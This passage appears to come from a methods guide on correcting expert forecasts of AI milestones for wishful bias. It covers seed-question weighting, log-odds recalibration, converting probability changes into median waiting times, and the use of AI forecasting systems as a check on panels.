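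A panel may also need more seed questions than its members are willing to answer. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's view that ten are not enough to tell whether an expert is calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between calibrations would take 1,546 judgments. Weighting experts equally avoids this problem, but it gives the developer's forecast as much weight as the family doctor's.

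A further weakness of seed questions about AI is that one new model can change many of the answers at once. If it surprises everybody, even a well-calibrated expert will miss many questions in the same direction. In Calleo's simulations, where the seed questions shared a common cause, a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies on conflict, terrorism and the oil market, 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Each added question helps less, and if every pair of answers has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions provides no more information than about 15 independent ones.

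Suppose the 20 seed questions in the example should count as only 12. The simplest correction multiplies each T by 12/20, which raises the psychiatrist's calibration score to 0.21 and the developer's to 0.06. The weights become about 60%, 25% and 14%, and the probability of empathic AI by 2040 rises from 34% to 45%. This technical assumption changes the forecast by 11 points, more than the roughly 7-point effect that laboratory studies suggest for a wish. An organiser who uses Cooke's model should publish the result under several such assumptions, together with the equal-weight average.

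### Recalibrating probabilities

Recalibration changes the forecasts themselves. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, combined it with weighting. Collins's *Better forecasting* explains that the project gave its top forecasters extra weight and then "extremised" the combined forecast, moving it away from 50%. This makes sense if each forecaster has only some of the evidence. Five people who each say 70% for different reasons may together have grounds for 90%.

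A common formula for recalibration works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the stated probability and q is the corrected one. The analyst chooses a and b to fit past forecasts whose outcomes are known. A negative a lowers every probability. A b above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and a b below 1 moves them towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. With a = 0 and b = 1, the forecasts don't change.

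Suppose a panel's past forecasts of milestones it wanted were too high and too confident, and the best fit is a = −0.4 and b = 0.8. For a new forecast of 80%, the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The corrected log-odds are −0.4 + 0.8 × 1.39 = 0.71, a probability of 67%.

To correct specifically for wishes, an analyst could add a third term, c × v, where v is the expert's value rating for the milestone. If the milestones that experts wanted happened less often than other milestones with the same stated probability, c would be negative. The desirability adjustment that some Delphi panels use assumes that any link between hopes and forecasts is a bias, whereas this method uses outcomes to test whether it is. If experts were hopeful because they knew more, their high probabilities would have proved right, and c would be close to zero or even positive.

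Finding enough past forecasts to fit a correction is difficult. Falconer and colleagues describe a more flexible method that learns each expert's biases from earlier estimates with known answers, and note that it cannot be used without them. Few experts have forecast dates for dozens of AI milestones that have since resolved, and even fewer recorded at the time how much they wanted those milestones to be reached. An analyst might have to fit one correction for the whole panel, which would treat its hopeful and fearful members as equally prone to wishful bias.

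Gruetzemacher and his co-authors faced this shortage of outcomes in their 2018 survey. They had asked four questions about events possible within about three years, including whether highly automated cars would be available by the end of 2019 and fully automated ones by the end of 2021. Not all the outcomes were known when they wrote their paper, so they tried "naïve calibration". They assumed that nobody without inside information should give any future event a probability of 0% or 100%, and flagged the 41 of 157 experts who had done so at least once.

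The flag had no clear relationship with the experts' median dates for any of the five milestones. It was related to the width of their ranges for the two hardest milestones, in which AI could do 99% of human tasks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered the results inconclusive and recommended a more careful experiment. The rule was also rough. An expert who gave fully automated cars a 0% chance by the end of 2021 was overconfident in principle, but her forecast was right and would get a perfect Brier score.

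Whatever correction an organiser uses, readers should be able to see what it changed. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, shows this on its web page *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). The page gives the experts' original medians and their calibrated forecasts for six events, along with probabilities from Metaculus and three AI forecasting systems.

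### Turning a change in probability into years

A ministry that asked for a date will want to know how many years a correction is worth. The answer depends on how the chance of reaching the milestone changes over time. The simplest assumption is that the chance is the same every year, as long as the milestone hasn't been reached yet. If P is the probability within five years, then

median wait in years = 5 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − P)

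| Probability within five years | Chance each year | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.9% | 5 years |
| 40% | 9.7% | 6.8 years |
| 20% | 4.4% | 15.5 years |
| 10% | 2.1% | 32.9 years |

Subtracting ten percentage points therefore delays the median by less than two years if the forecast was 50%, but by more than 17 years if it was 20%. At 20%, most of the wait falls after the five years the expert was asked about, so a small change in the yearly chance adds up over decades. A claim that wishful bias makes experts "ten years too early" means little without the probability they originally gave.

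The result also depends on whether the analyst subtracts percentage points or log-odds. Subtracting 0.4 from the log-odds lowers 50% to 40%, just as subtracting ten points does, but it lowers 20% to about 14% rather than 10%. The median wait then rises from 15.5 years to about 22, compared with 33 when the analyst subtracts ten points.

A constant yearly chance is a poor assumption when progress is speeding up, because the chance should be higher in later years. Suppose instead that it starts near zero and grows steadily. A forecast of 20% within five years then gives a median wait of 8.8 years, and a forecast of 10% gives 12.8. The ten-point correction moves the date by four years, compared with 17 under a constant chance. For AI, where progress has surprised most forecasters since 2022, assuming a constant chance probably makes corrections look much larger than they should.

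The ministry would do better not to choose a formula for the later years. It can instead ask each expert for probabilities by 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2070, correct each probability, and read the median date from the corrected curve. If the curve has not reached 50% by 2070, the ministry should report that instead of extrapolating to a date.

### AI forecasters as a check

An AI system has no medical career to lose, so its forecasts might show how the evidence looks to someone without a personal stake. This check would be useful only if AI systems forecast well, and they now do on ordinary questions about current events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a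 gap at least that large about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

Choosing the right systems still matters. A team of all 274 bots was about 12 points behind the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A ministry that asked any available chatbot might therefore get a much worse forecast than it would expect from the headline result.

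Some of AI's success may also come from copying people. Dominus calculated that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, most of them AI systems, did worse than the market price they had been shown. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that copies the market also copies any wishful bias in its prices, and many questions about 2040 have no market to copy.

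AI systems have done much worse at forecasting science. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, focusing on those after each model's training data ended. The models were fairly good at choosing which technical approach would succeed. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, they were right only about half the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. They were also overconfident.

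All six models gave dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years. If this held for other milestones, a panel that compared its dates with an AI system's could mistake the system's error for its own wishful bias. But part of the error may come from how Wu and colleagues chose the events. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives ten advances a median date of January 2026. About five should arrive earlier and five later, but a collection that ends in March 2026 would include the early ones and miss most of the late ones. Her forecasts would then look too late even though they were calibrated.

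Given the same evidence, human participants correctly answered about 73% of yes-or-no questions on 100 advances in AI, and GPT-4o about 52.5%. The participants were supposed to skip anything they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, the earliest of the six models, so newer systems might do better. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers need to find out how quickly this success fades on other kinds of question. Questions about the dates of distant milestones are among those other kinds.

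Forecasts made by AI systems are probably also influenced by wishes. Language models learn from text by people who hoped for or feared the same milestones, and the companies that train them have a large financial interest in what the public expects of AI. A ministry could test for this bias by asking a system the same question many times, sometimes on behalf of a developer who wants empathic machines and sometimes on behalf of a doctor who fears them. If the forecast date depends on who is asking, it reflects hopes as well as evidence.

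Given these limits, an AI forecast is more useful for raising questions about the panel's dates than as another vote. The organiser could give several systems from different companies the same resolution criteria and evidence as the panel, then compare their dates with the panel's. If the panel's dates are earlier for nearly every milestone it wants and later for nearly every one it doesn't want, wishful bias is a good explanation, and the organiser can ask the panel for its reasons. A system that is too cautious would give later dates than the panel for both kinds of milestone.

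### When past errors are a poor guide

The main objection to weighting and recalibration is that they assume experts will keep making the same mistakes. For AGI, Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to people who are good at forecasting in general. Doing well on seed questions about last year's trials may be little evidence that someone can forecast the 2040s.

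At the end of 2022, almost all the milestones that researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey had expected by then were late, so an analyst could reasonably have moved the remaining dates later. That correction would have made the forecasts for 2026 worse, because AI reached six of the milestones forecast for that year by the middle of 2023.

Leaving forecasts uncorrected is also a guess, since it assumes that the bias is zero. A cautious analyst can apply only part of the fitted correction, such as half. She can also fit the correction on milestones that resolved up to 2024 and check whether it would have improved forecasts for 2025 and 2026. If it wouldn't have, she should drop it.

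A correction for wishful bias may stay useful for longer than a correction for the pace of progress. Suppose that in a fast period, milestones that experts wanted arrived two years before their forecast dates, and milestones they didn't want arrived five years before. In a slow period, the wanted ones might arrive four years late and the unwanted ones one year late. The forecasts would then be three and a half years too late on average in the fast period and two and a half years too early in the slow one, so a correction for pace fitted to one period would make forecasts worse in the other. But the three-year gap between wanted and unwanted milestones is the same in both. An analyst could correct for it by moving the forecast dates of wanted milestones a year and a half later and those of unwanted ones a year and a half earlier, without assuming that AI progress will speed up or slow down.

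This works only if progress toward wanted and unwanted milestones speeds up together. If experts mostly want progress in medicine and mostly fear progress in hacking, and hacking happens to advance faster, the analyst will mistake the difference for wishful bias. The method also doesn't help where no forecast has resolved, as with machines that share a patient's feelings. The ministry has no past errors from which to estimate a correction for those forecasts, but it could publish separate forecasts from the experts who want such a machine and those who don't.
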